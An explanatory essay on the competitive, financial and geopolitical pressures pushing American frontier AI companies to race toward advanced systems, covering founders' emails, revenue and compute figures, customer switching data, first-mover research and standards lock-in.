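# Why American AI developers feel pressure to reach advanced systems first

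## Who is racing, and what do they fear someone else will reach first?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of the leading ones are American, and their executives often justify not slowing down by saying that someone else would build advanced systems first. In 2015, OpenAI's founders worried about Google. In Washington, the worry is now mostly about China, while the companies worry constantly about each other.

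### The companies

Five American companies are usually named as the competitors. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers started in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, grew out of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Meta, the owner of Facebook, trains a family of models called Muse. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX.

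All five depend on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. It comes mostly from specialized chips in large data centers. Nvidia designs most of those chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Google and Meta can pay for data centers with advertising revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic have had to take money from bigger technology companies. Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so Google is financing a competitor of its own laboratory. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

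The Chinese developers that Americans watch most closely are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. They have less money and fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. Transformer reported that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, less than a sixth of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Chinese companies are strongest in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In The Wire China, AI governance researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke credit DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot with setting the world standard for these models. American companies mostly keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access, so a rival that gives away a model nearly as good is a commercial problem for them.

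As of December 2026, Anthropic has the top-ranked public model. Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and Google's Gemini 4 is also in the leading group. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best closed ones by about three months. These rankings cover only released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones in-house, so outsiders cannot be sure who is ahead.

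### What they are trying to reach

The stated goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most or all human cognitive work, but definitions differ. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, define it as a system that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than replacing an average office worker. They also note that a few people think AGI is already here. Without a shared definition, developers have no agreed point at which they could conclude that the race is over and ease off.

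The step beyond AGI is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. (The Trump administration also uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI of every kind.) Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap between superintelligence and people might be as wide as the gap between people and frogs. Many developers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems that can do AI research produce more capable successors, which do the research better still. If that happens, an initial lead of a few months could grow very large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the process has begun. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) attributes a drastic acceleration since the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

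Being late with AGI might be worse than being late with a phone or a search engine because of first-mover advantage, the extra benefit of arriving first rather than second. Estimates of AI's total value don't measure this advantage. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, cite estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. That is a reason to want AI, but the sum goes to everyone who makes or uses it. If the first developer would collect only slightly more than the next one, there is little reason to hurry.

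China's 2017 national AI plan also set out "to build China's first-mover advantage" in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, quoted those words on an opening slide about racing.

### Two races

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson counts two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies ("perhaps just two", at most a dozen) and the other between the United States and China. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, find five races between the United States and China alone, only one of which is to invent AGI. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), the former Pentagon official Mark Beall distinguishes rivalry with China, a familiar contest between great powers, from a race toward superintelligence that sets humanity against its own creations, and warns that confusing them "invites catastrophe". Ferguson's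 division is the most useful for explaining how companies behave, because companies and countries stand to lose different things.

A company that falls behind loses customers, then staff, then the ability to raise money for its next data center. This can happen within months. The rivals sell to the same customers and recruit from the same pool of elite engineers and data scientists, which Ferguson estimates in the hundreds. They also compete for the same investors. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, days after SpaceX, and OpenAI was reportedly planning to follow. Analysts quoted by Michigan Public (2026) called it "a race to reach public markets".

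A country that falls behind may lose economic position or, in the worst case, its security. This damage is slower and much harder to measure than the damage to a company that falls behind. All five American companies also answer to one government, whereas no authority can make rules for both the United States and China. If Congress passed a law that slowed every American developer by six months, the order among the companies would barely change, and each could obey without fear of being overtaken by the others. But the United States would lose six months against China.

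Worry about China can remove restraints on competition at home. In a recent case Ferguson describes, the White House was about to issue an order in May 2026 under which developers could voluntarily submit advanced models for federal review before release. President Trump postponed it, telling reporters that America was leading China and that "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". He signed a weaker version in June.

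Developers also link their own race to national competition when it suits them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper on the race argument in American policy, describes how the large AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, adopted the language of national competition when the government asked for comments on its AI plan. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke go further, arguing that the race to AGI is between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

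That may be too strong, since China does have capable developers and some of their leaders want AGI. But a thought experiment supports its main point. If every Chinese laboratory closed tomorrow, OpenAI would still have Anthropic and Google as rivals, and there is no obvious reason to think it would train its next model more slowly. Fear of China can explain why the United States as a whole would not want to stop, but not why one American company hurries to beat another.

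### Google, the original rival

The race between companies is also older, at least judging by the private correspondence of the people who started it. Much of that correspondence is public because Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024.

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get startup-like pay if it worked. Musk replied that night that this was "Probably worth a conversation". Both messages are in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection of court documents.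 A month later, in an email listed in The Tech Emails Files, Altman described the mission as being "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". OpenAI launched publicly that December.

Altman's argument depends almost entirely on its opening premise, that nobody can stop AI. If that is true, staying out of the race changes only who wins, so even someone who would prefer AI to arrive much later has a reason to build it quickly. The other premise is that Google would be a bad winner. Musk thought so too, writing in 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world" philosophy, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. In February of that year, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating such a mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was "far better to overestimate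 than underestimate competitors". This is sensible advice for one company, but if every company follows it, each will race against competitors it believes are moving faster than they are.

By 2017, OpenAI feared Google and needed money to compete with it. OpenAI (2024) published emails from the period in a post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, explained in June 2017 that a university laboratory had once been able to keep up with Google because a bigger cluster of chips only let Google run more experiments at once. New methods now allowed a single experiment to be 100 times larger in about the same time, so the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times bigger than before. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's main AI research group, had around 100,000 graphics processors (the chips used in training). OpenAI had 600.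 He wrote that OpenAI needed, among other things, to "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

Donations were unlikely to cover that, and the founders began to discuss a for-profit company. That discussion was already under way on July 21, when Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," and called it "Maybe another reason to change course".

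The talks broke down over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. On September 20, 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk about Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They added that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up OpenAI so that Musk could become a dictator instead. Musk ended the discussion the same day. Shortly before resigning as co-chair in February 2018, he warned that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied with a plan for major expansion, but said OpenAI should not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Musk launched xAI in July 2023 and described it as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, Fortune (2023) reported.

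These emails are limited evidence of the founders' motives. OpenAI chose and redacted the ones in its post to rebut Musk, although the September 2017 message also appears in the court documents with almost identical wording. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, so the trial did not settle what the founders had intended. Altman was also courting Musk as a very rich potential backer in 2015, so he had reason to emphasize a fear that Musk shared. In the September message, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" The founders' fear of Google looks genuine, but it was mixed with concerns about money and personal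 control from early on.

### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

The researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, according to Transformer, but their new company also trains frontier models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the belief that AI's impact might rival that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that it might not go well. One argument for taking part is that some dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable models, so people who want to study it need such models. *The Checklist*, an insider's essay on the company's plans, says that Anthropic's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". On that view, a failed training run sets back the company's safety work as well as its business.

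The other argument is that a careful company can influence its rivals by succeeding commercially, because they then have to compete with it on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and presents it as a middle way between building recklessly fast and not building at all, which either deprives people of AI's benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Some evidence suggests that it can work. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied safeguards to levels of capability, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones.

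Like Altman's 2015 email, this reasoning holds that AI is coming regardless, so better people should be among those who build it. But Anthropic's version requires a place near the front and does not obviously require first place. Critics think the company no longer keeps to that distinction. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier, and that it later pushed the frontier without acknowledging any change of policy. Whatever its leaders said earlier, Anthropic is clearly pushing the frontier now.

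A more general worry is that founding a company to keep AI out of the wrong hands adds a competitor. OpenAI started as a counterweight to Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and xAI presented itself as an alternative to OpenAI. Each had a reason that sounded protective, but each also became another well-funded company for the others to fear. Google might have moved just as fast without them, though this can't be tested.

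### What being first is supposed to bring

All of these fears assume that the winner gets something the runner-up does not. Abraham and colleagues give a compact list. Whoever makes the decisive advances in AGI first, they write, could plausibly gain:

- influence over standards
- access to new markets
- geopolitical leverage
- military advantage

The wording is cautious, and they cite little support for the list, only a 1992 review of first-mover advantage from the marketing literature and a 2025 RAND paper. They also say that a developer in second place might benefit from the leader's work, and that the incentives would change if this benefit exceeded that of leading. Kahl and Mitre also doubt that being first will prove decisive as frontier models become easier to obtain.

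The list also mixes prizes for companies with prizes for states. New markets would go to OpenAI or Anthropic, while military advantage would go to the United States, and only if the government could turn a company's model into a military capability before a rival caught up. An executive who cites the military danger of coming second is describing a loss that would fall mainly on the country. Evidence that a company profits from being early does not show that this danger is real.

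## What does a company gain by being first, and does the gain last?

A company that releases the best AI model can earn billions of dollars from it within months. But recent leads have been short, and prices tend to fall when a rival catches up. The value of being first therefore depends on how much the leader can earn before that happens and how many customers it keeps afterwards.

### How a lead turns into money

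Training a frontier model costs the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million use it. Answering their requests costs extra, but much less than customers pay. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. After the cost of serving customers, about 85 cents of each dollar of sales was left. A developer with few customers has to cover a similar research bill with far less money.

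The best model can also command a higher price. A company that uses AI to write software will probably notice a gap between the best model and the second best that someone planning a holiday may not, because an engineer has to fix each failure. A model that fails at 5% of tasks instead of 10% halves the repair work, so it may be a bargain even at twice the price. Heavy business users also spend far more than ordinary subscribers. Anthropic's business users without Claude Code, its programming tool, spend less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those with it spend about 20 times as much, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

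Those sales help to pay for the next model. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in December 2026 that the company earns revenue in order to fund AI development, Huxiu reports. Anthropic comes closer to covering its costs from sales. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had spent very little of its investors' money. Google depends less on AI sales because its advertising could pay for a recovery after a bad year.

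Strong researchers also tend to join the leader, where they can work on the best models with the most chips and own shares that are likely to rise. A rich company that is behind can still hire them, but it has to pay more. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. The people who move also take what they know with them, which shortens the lead of the company they left.

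Customers can also be slow to leave. A business that adopts a model connects it to its files and software, puts it through a security review, and trains staff to use it. Its engineers write instructions and tests for that model. Over time, the assistant also stores past conversations and notes on how the business works. Moving to a rival means redoing much of this. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, argues that leads on benchmarks fade in 6 to 12 months while switching costs last. If that is right, a company can keep its commercial lead long after rivals match its technology.

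The largest gain may come from becoming the platform through which other companies reach their customers. If people start with an assistant when they want to shop, book a flight or choose software, then shops, airlines and software makers have to deal with whoever owns it. The owner can charge for advertising or take a commission, much as Google does with search and Apple with its app store. More users would attract more outside businesses, which would make the assistant more useful and bring in more users. This is a network effect like the one that helps technical standards spread.

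So far this is mostly a hope. OpenAI's advertising business reached $3 billion in annualized revenue (one period's sales projected over a year) in early December 2026. That was only about 6% of its total revenue, and Huxiu points out that the projection used sales from Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days in the United States.

### A three-month lead in numbers

In a hypothetical example of how these effects combine, two companies each spend $4 billion training equally good models. One releases its model three months before the other, and both models are obsolete a year after the first release.

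While the leader is alone, it sells 100 units of usage a month at $20 million each. Serving a unit costs $5 million, so it makes $1.5 billion a month before training costs. Then the rival arrives and the price falls by 60%, to $8 million. Cheaper AI doubles total usage to 200 units, which the companies split evenly. Each now makes $0.3 billion a month.

| Illustrative figures, in billions of dollars | Released first | Released three months later |
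|---|---|---|
| Earned during the three-month lead | 4.5 | 0 |
| Earned in the following nine months | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Cost of training | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Profit or loss | +3.2 | −1.3 |

The companies built the same product at the same cost, but the leader made a profit and the other company lost money. Almost two thirds of the leader's earnings came in the first quarter of the year. The $4.5 billion it earned during its lead accounts for the whole difference between the two companies' results, and is more than either spent on training. Each company would therefore have reason to pay a great deal to finish three months sooner, even if customers gained little from getting the product earlier.

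The result depends heavily on how long the lead lasts. If the rival caught up in 19 days instead of three months, the leader's profit would be about $0.35 billion. If lock-in let the leader keep 60% of usage after a three-month lead, instead of half, its profit would rise to about $3.7 billion and the rival's loss would grow to about $1.8 billion. A rival that could copy the model for $1 billion would make $1.7 billion despite arriving late. Whether hurrying is profitable depends on which of these cases is closest to the real market.

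### What happened to earlier pioneers

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery traced the benefits of moving first to technological leadership, early control of scarce assets, and buyers' switching costs. All three have counterparts in AI, where the scarce assets are chips, electricity and researchers.

Lieberman and Montgomery also explained why latecomers sometimes win. A latecomer can copy the pioneer's work for less than the pioneer spent on it, and can wait until it is clear what customers want. The pioneer may also be slow to adapt when the technology changes. AI developers are quite exposed to copying, because researchers change employers and rivals can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation.

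Early studies seemed to favor pioneers, which held around 30% of their markets on average. But those studies mostly used data on companies that still existed, so they tended to miss pioneers that had failed. They also often relied on managers to say whether their own business had been a pioneer. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to correct these problems by using reports published at the time. They traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including brands that had disappeared.

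Golder and Tellis found much worse results for pioneers. About 47% had failed, their average market share was 10%, and they still led in only 11% of the categories. The researchers also looked at "early leaders", the brands that led during a market's early growth phase. These had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, yet only 8% had failed and their average share was 28%.

Those percentages can't be read as odds for OpenAI, because the sample was mainly consumer goods in markets that took years or decades to develop, and none of the products could help design its own successor. An AI developer might also be first with one model and third with the next, whereas a product category has only one pioneer. But the study undermines the assumption that whoever opens a market will keep it. It also gives some support for racing, since companies that were ahead while a market was growing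 quickly tended to do well.

### ChatGPT, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design underlying it, in 2017, and Google had experimental chatbots that it had not widely released. OpenAI benefited as the first to sell the product, though Google had invented much of the technology.

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The New York Times reported. People who took their questions to a chatbot might stop using Google's search engine, where the company sells most of its advertising. Google announced a competitor, Bard, in February 2023. An error in Bard's promotional material contributed to a one-day fall of about $100 billion in the market value of Google's parent company, according to Reuters. In April, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google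 Brain and DeepMind.

ChatGPT has kept its early lead with consumers. Huxiu reports that it passed 100 million paying users in December 2026, four years after its launch and despite many capable competitors. People knew the name and were in the habit of using it. Its lasting lead is good evidence that being early can benefit a company for a long time in the consumer market.

Being first did not keep OpenAI ahead in revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI reportedly took in about $10 billion.

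The two totals are not directly comparable, because the companies count sales made through partners differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow American accounting rules. Adjusting OpenAI's figures to match Anthropic's method raised its annualized revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion.

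Applying the same ratio to the third quarter would raise OpenAI's $10 billion to about $14 billion. The correction is rough because the share of partner sales may change from month to month, but it suggests Anthropic's lead was closer to 20% than to the 70% in the headline figures. Even so, Anthropic, which released its first chatbot after ChatGPT, had overtaken OpenAI in under four years.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's position largely to its early focus on business customers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. A ChatGPT subscriber on a $20 plan who doubles their use still pays $20, while the extra use costs OpenAI money. A business that starts by using AI to help programmers with small tasks and later automates most of its software development may spend a hundred times more. Supporters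 of first-mover advantage could fairly say that Anthropic was also early, but in a different and more lucrative market.

### How quickly customers move

The clearest evidence of switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's overall intelligence test and cost 40% as much per task. A little over two weeks after its release, Astra accounted for 23.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter, according to figures in Huxiu.

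That advantage lasted 19 days, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which came close to Fable 5.1 on most tasks at 40% of the price. In its fourth week, Opus 5.5 took 33.4% of OpenRouter spending. Google, which had been well behind in early September, released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the new model's share was 5.9%, about a quarter of its predecessor's share at the same point after release.

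Artificial Analysis had ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in the world, so the penalty for not being best seems severe, though test quality is only part of the explanation. Some early users found the model hard to work with, and Sam Altman admitted on release day that OpenAI had work to do on that. OpenRouter data also overstates how easily customers switch, because developers choose the service partly so that they can change models without rewriting their software. A bank that has spent six months connecting Claude to its records is unlikely to switch after 19 days.

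Other data show a slower shift between developers. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to spending data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Customers may also decide they are buying too much AI overall. Axios describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. Those companies have a reason to try cheaper models, whichever developer is ahead.

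Anthropic's strongest evidence of customer loyalty is a net revenue retention of about 900%, which Rijo found in its filing. This means that the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after subtracting those who left. PitchBook had estimated only 140% to 170% in June. Anthropic's figure rules out a large loss of customers, but it is weak evidence of lock-in, because customers in a booming market may spend more with several suppliers at once. A better test would be whether customers stayed through a year in which Anthropic's models were clearly worse than a rival's.

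The third quarter was a mild version of that test. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had slipped in practical quality relative to the competition, and the company's revenue growth fell to 47% over the quarter, from 144% in the one before. Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion. OpenAI did worse during its weak spell in the autumn. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below its internal expectations, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Anthropic's business customers may be less likely to leave, though two episodes are too few to be sure.

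Anthropic does not seem to regard its customers as locked in. Kahn reports that much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering lower prices to those who sign multi-year deals with minimum spending. It would have less need for these discounts if stored context and integrations already made leaving impractical. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* likewise describes deep integration as something Anthropic still has to achieve.

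Developers do not always control how their models reach customers. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's cloud marketplace in November 2026. A business that buys AI through a large cloud provider may be able to switch models without changing its supplier or billing arrangements. In December, OpenAI reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to the programming tool Cursor, which now belongs to Elon Musk and is called Grok Build. OpenAI is one of the suppliers to that product, which a competitor controls.

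Prices have fallen even faster than rankings have changed. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. The price fell more than 99%, from $20 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A company still relying on its 2022 model would have had to cut its price by about as much to compete.

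Leaders partly escape falling prices by releasing better models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, according to Anthropic, price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. That is about 5% of a quarter's sales. Growth in usage easily outweighed the loss, so cheaper AI has not yet shrunk the industry, but it has made any particular lead worth less each month.

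### Bills that stay the same when customers leave

A developer has to reserve compute years before it knows how good its models will be or how many people will want them. Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo says these will fall due over about two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments outside that total. The $895.4 billion alone equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

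Buying compute at the last minute is expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term deals, which cost considerably more than long-term ones. That spending and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations were the main reasons it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million profit the quarter before.

Anthropic must pay much of the money it has committed no matter how little its customers use its models. As of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion in future business, according to Kahn. If a rival releases a clearly better model, sales can shrink within weeks while the data center bills stay the same. Anthropic's adjusted margin was 15% in the third quarter, so a 15% fall in revenue with unchanged costs would eliminate that profit. The company would then have less to spend on its next model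 just when it needed a better one. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

Large spending commitments change why a company wants a lead. A company with small fixed costs might accept second place and a modest profit, but one that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars needs its models to stay good enough to fill the data centers it has reserved. Executives signed these deals voluntarily, partly to avoid running short of compute if demand kept rising, but the deals make slowing down much more expensive.

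When its growth stopped, OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By November 6 it had raised about $11 billion, Huxiu reports. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, $20 billion more than it had forecast. Its suppliers are also at risk. Oracle borrowed heavily to build data centers under a contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion, and by December the cost of insuring Oracle's debt had reached a record high.

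One disappointing model would not necessarily ruin OpenAI. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the current rate of spending. A developer with spare computing capacity can also use it for research or rent it out. Some of Anthropic's largest commitments are to competitors, including about $121 billion to Google and a further sum to SpaceX's AI division, so Google would profit from Anthropic's success even if Gemini fell behind again. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which own few data centers and have no other large business, have the most to lose by falling behind.

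Selling shares to the public adds to the pressure. Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.34 billion, more than any company before it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). In early December its shares were 45% above their offering price. The listing gives Anthropic money to spend on compute and gives investors published accounts to judge OpenAI against. According to Huxiu, one investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the listing's biggest loser.

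Shareholders cannot simply order Anthropic to go faster. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document companies file before selling shares, reports that a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An independent trust can choose a majority of the board, and Anthropic's legal form requires it to weigh the public benefit against profit. These protections limit investors' votes but don't control the share price, which affects how cheaply Anthropic can raise money and how attractive its shares are to the researchers it wants to hire. Martin argues in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the two companies planning to list their shares had a strong incentive not to slow down, even if their leaders sincerely wanted to.

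OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and this is already influencing what its staff work on. In a December memo reported by Huxiu, its president, Greg Brockman, told employees that "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of users as the company's most important measure before the listing. The new measure favors work that brings in money soon.

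## Can the first to spread its technology set the world's standards?

A company whose model is the best in the world for 19 days has little time to profit from it. But if thousands of other companies build products around its technology in that time, its influence could last for years. American officials apply the same reasoning to countries. They argue that if hospitals, banks and ministries around the world run on American chips and models, switching to Chinese ones later will be slow and expensive. This is a reason to enter foreign markets quickly, which is different from rushing to build the next model.

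### Who writes a standard

Standards are specifications that let products from different makers work together, or let buyers judge them by the same measure. A formal standard is one that a recognized standards body has approved. The main international body for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of two Geneva-based standards organizations. Each participating country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets out how an organization should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, also writes AI standards. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance that American experts can promote in the international committees.

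International standards can end up in law because World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on them where relevant ones exist. An early developer has some advantage in the committees that write these standards, because its engineers have practical experience and can bring a draft. But it still needs votes from countries with other interests. An international standard also typically takes about three years to write, and a frontier developer replaces its best model several times in that period.

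A technology becomes a de facto standard when most people use it, without any vote. How much its developer gains depends on whether rivals can use it too. OpenAI designed the format in which programmers send requests to its models. Many competitors, including DeepSeek, copied the format so that OpenAI's customers could switch to them without rewriting much software. Nvidia kept much more control over CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips, by supporting it only on its own hardware. Programmers have been writing for CUDA since 2007, and a rival chipmaker has to persuade them to adapt or redo that work.

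### How a small head start can decide a market

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how a few chance sales can decide which of two competing technologies wins. His model depends on increasing returns, here meaning that a technology becomes more useful to each person as more people adopt it.

Suppose that half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each technology is worth 10 points to buyers who prefer it and 6 to the rest, plus one point for every person already using it. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses once. At first they all pick their favorites. But if A gets five users ahead, even buyers who prefer B will choose A, because the five extra users outweigh the four-point difference in taste. Every later buyer then chooses A and its lead keeps growing, so B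 never recovers, even though half the buyers prefer it.

With no head start, each technology is equally likely to win, and the contest lasts 25 buyers on average. A few early users improve A's odds a lot, but only if buyers care enough about what others use. If each existing user adds a tenth of a point instead of a whole point, A has to get 41 users ahead to lock in the market, and a few early users barely help.

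| A's head start | A's chance of winning if each user adds 1 point | A's chance if each user adds 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 users | 70% | 52% |
| 4 users | 90% | 55% |

The better technology doesn't always win. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 points to the first buyer and gains one point with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 points and gains three with every ten. The first buyer picks A, and so does everyone else, even though B would have become more valuable than A after 30 adoptions.

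Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the typewriter keyboard was a real case of this. Typists learned the QWERTY layout of the 1870s, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists learned on the machines that employers had. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days, yet hardly anyone switched.

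In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that the Navy study was badly designed and noted that Dvorak, who stood to gain from it, may have been involved. A more careful government study in 1956 had found that retraining typists was not worth the cost. They also argued that when a rival technology is much better, somebody can profit by paying for the switch, as an employer could by retraining its typists. If they are right, lock-in protects a leader from slightly better rivals but not from far better ones.

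For AI, the answer probably differs between the layers of the AI stack (chips, data centers, models and applications). Programmers gain a lot when others use the same chips, because they share software and fix each other's problems. A bank in Nairobi gains much less when a bank in São Paulo uses the same AI model. In Arthur's model, buyers also choose only once, between technologies that never go out of date, whereas AI customers get a new choice every few months. Arthur's model therefore describes Nvidia's position better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

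### America's export program

The Trump administration expects adoption to bring lasting influence. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it proposed exporting the whole American AI stack, including its standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, arguing that countries unable to buy it would turn to rivals. It also wanted to counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies and to encourage American open-weight models, which it thought could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

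The same month, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). It aims to have American AI technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. The order created the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department has since renamed the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence".

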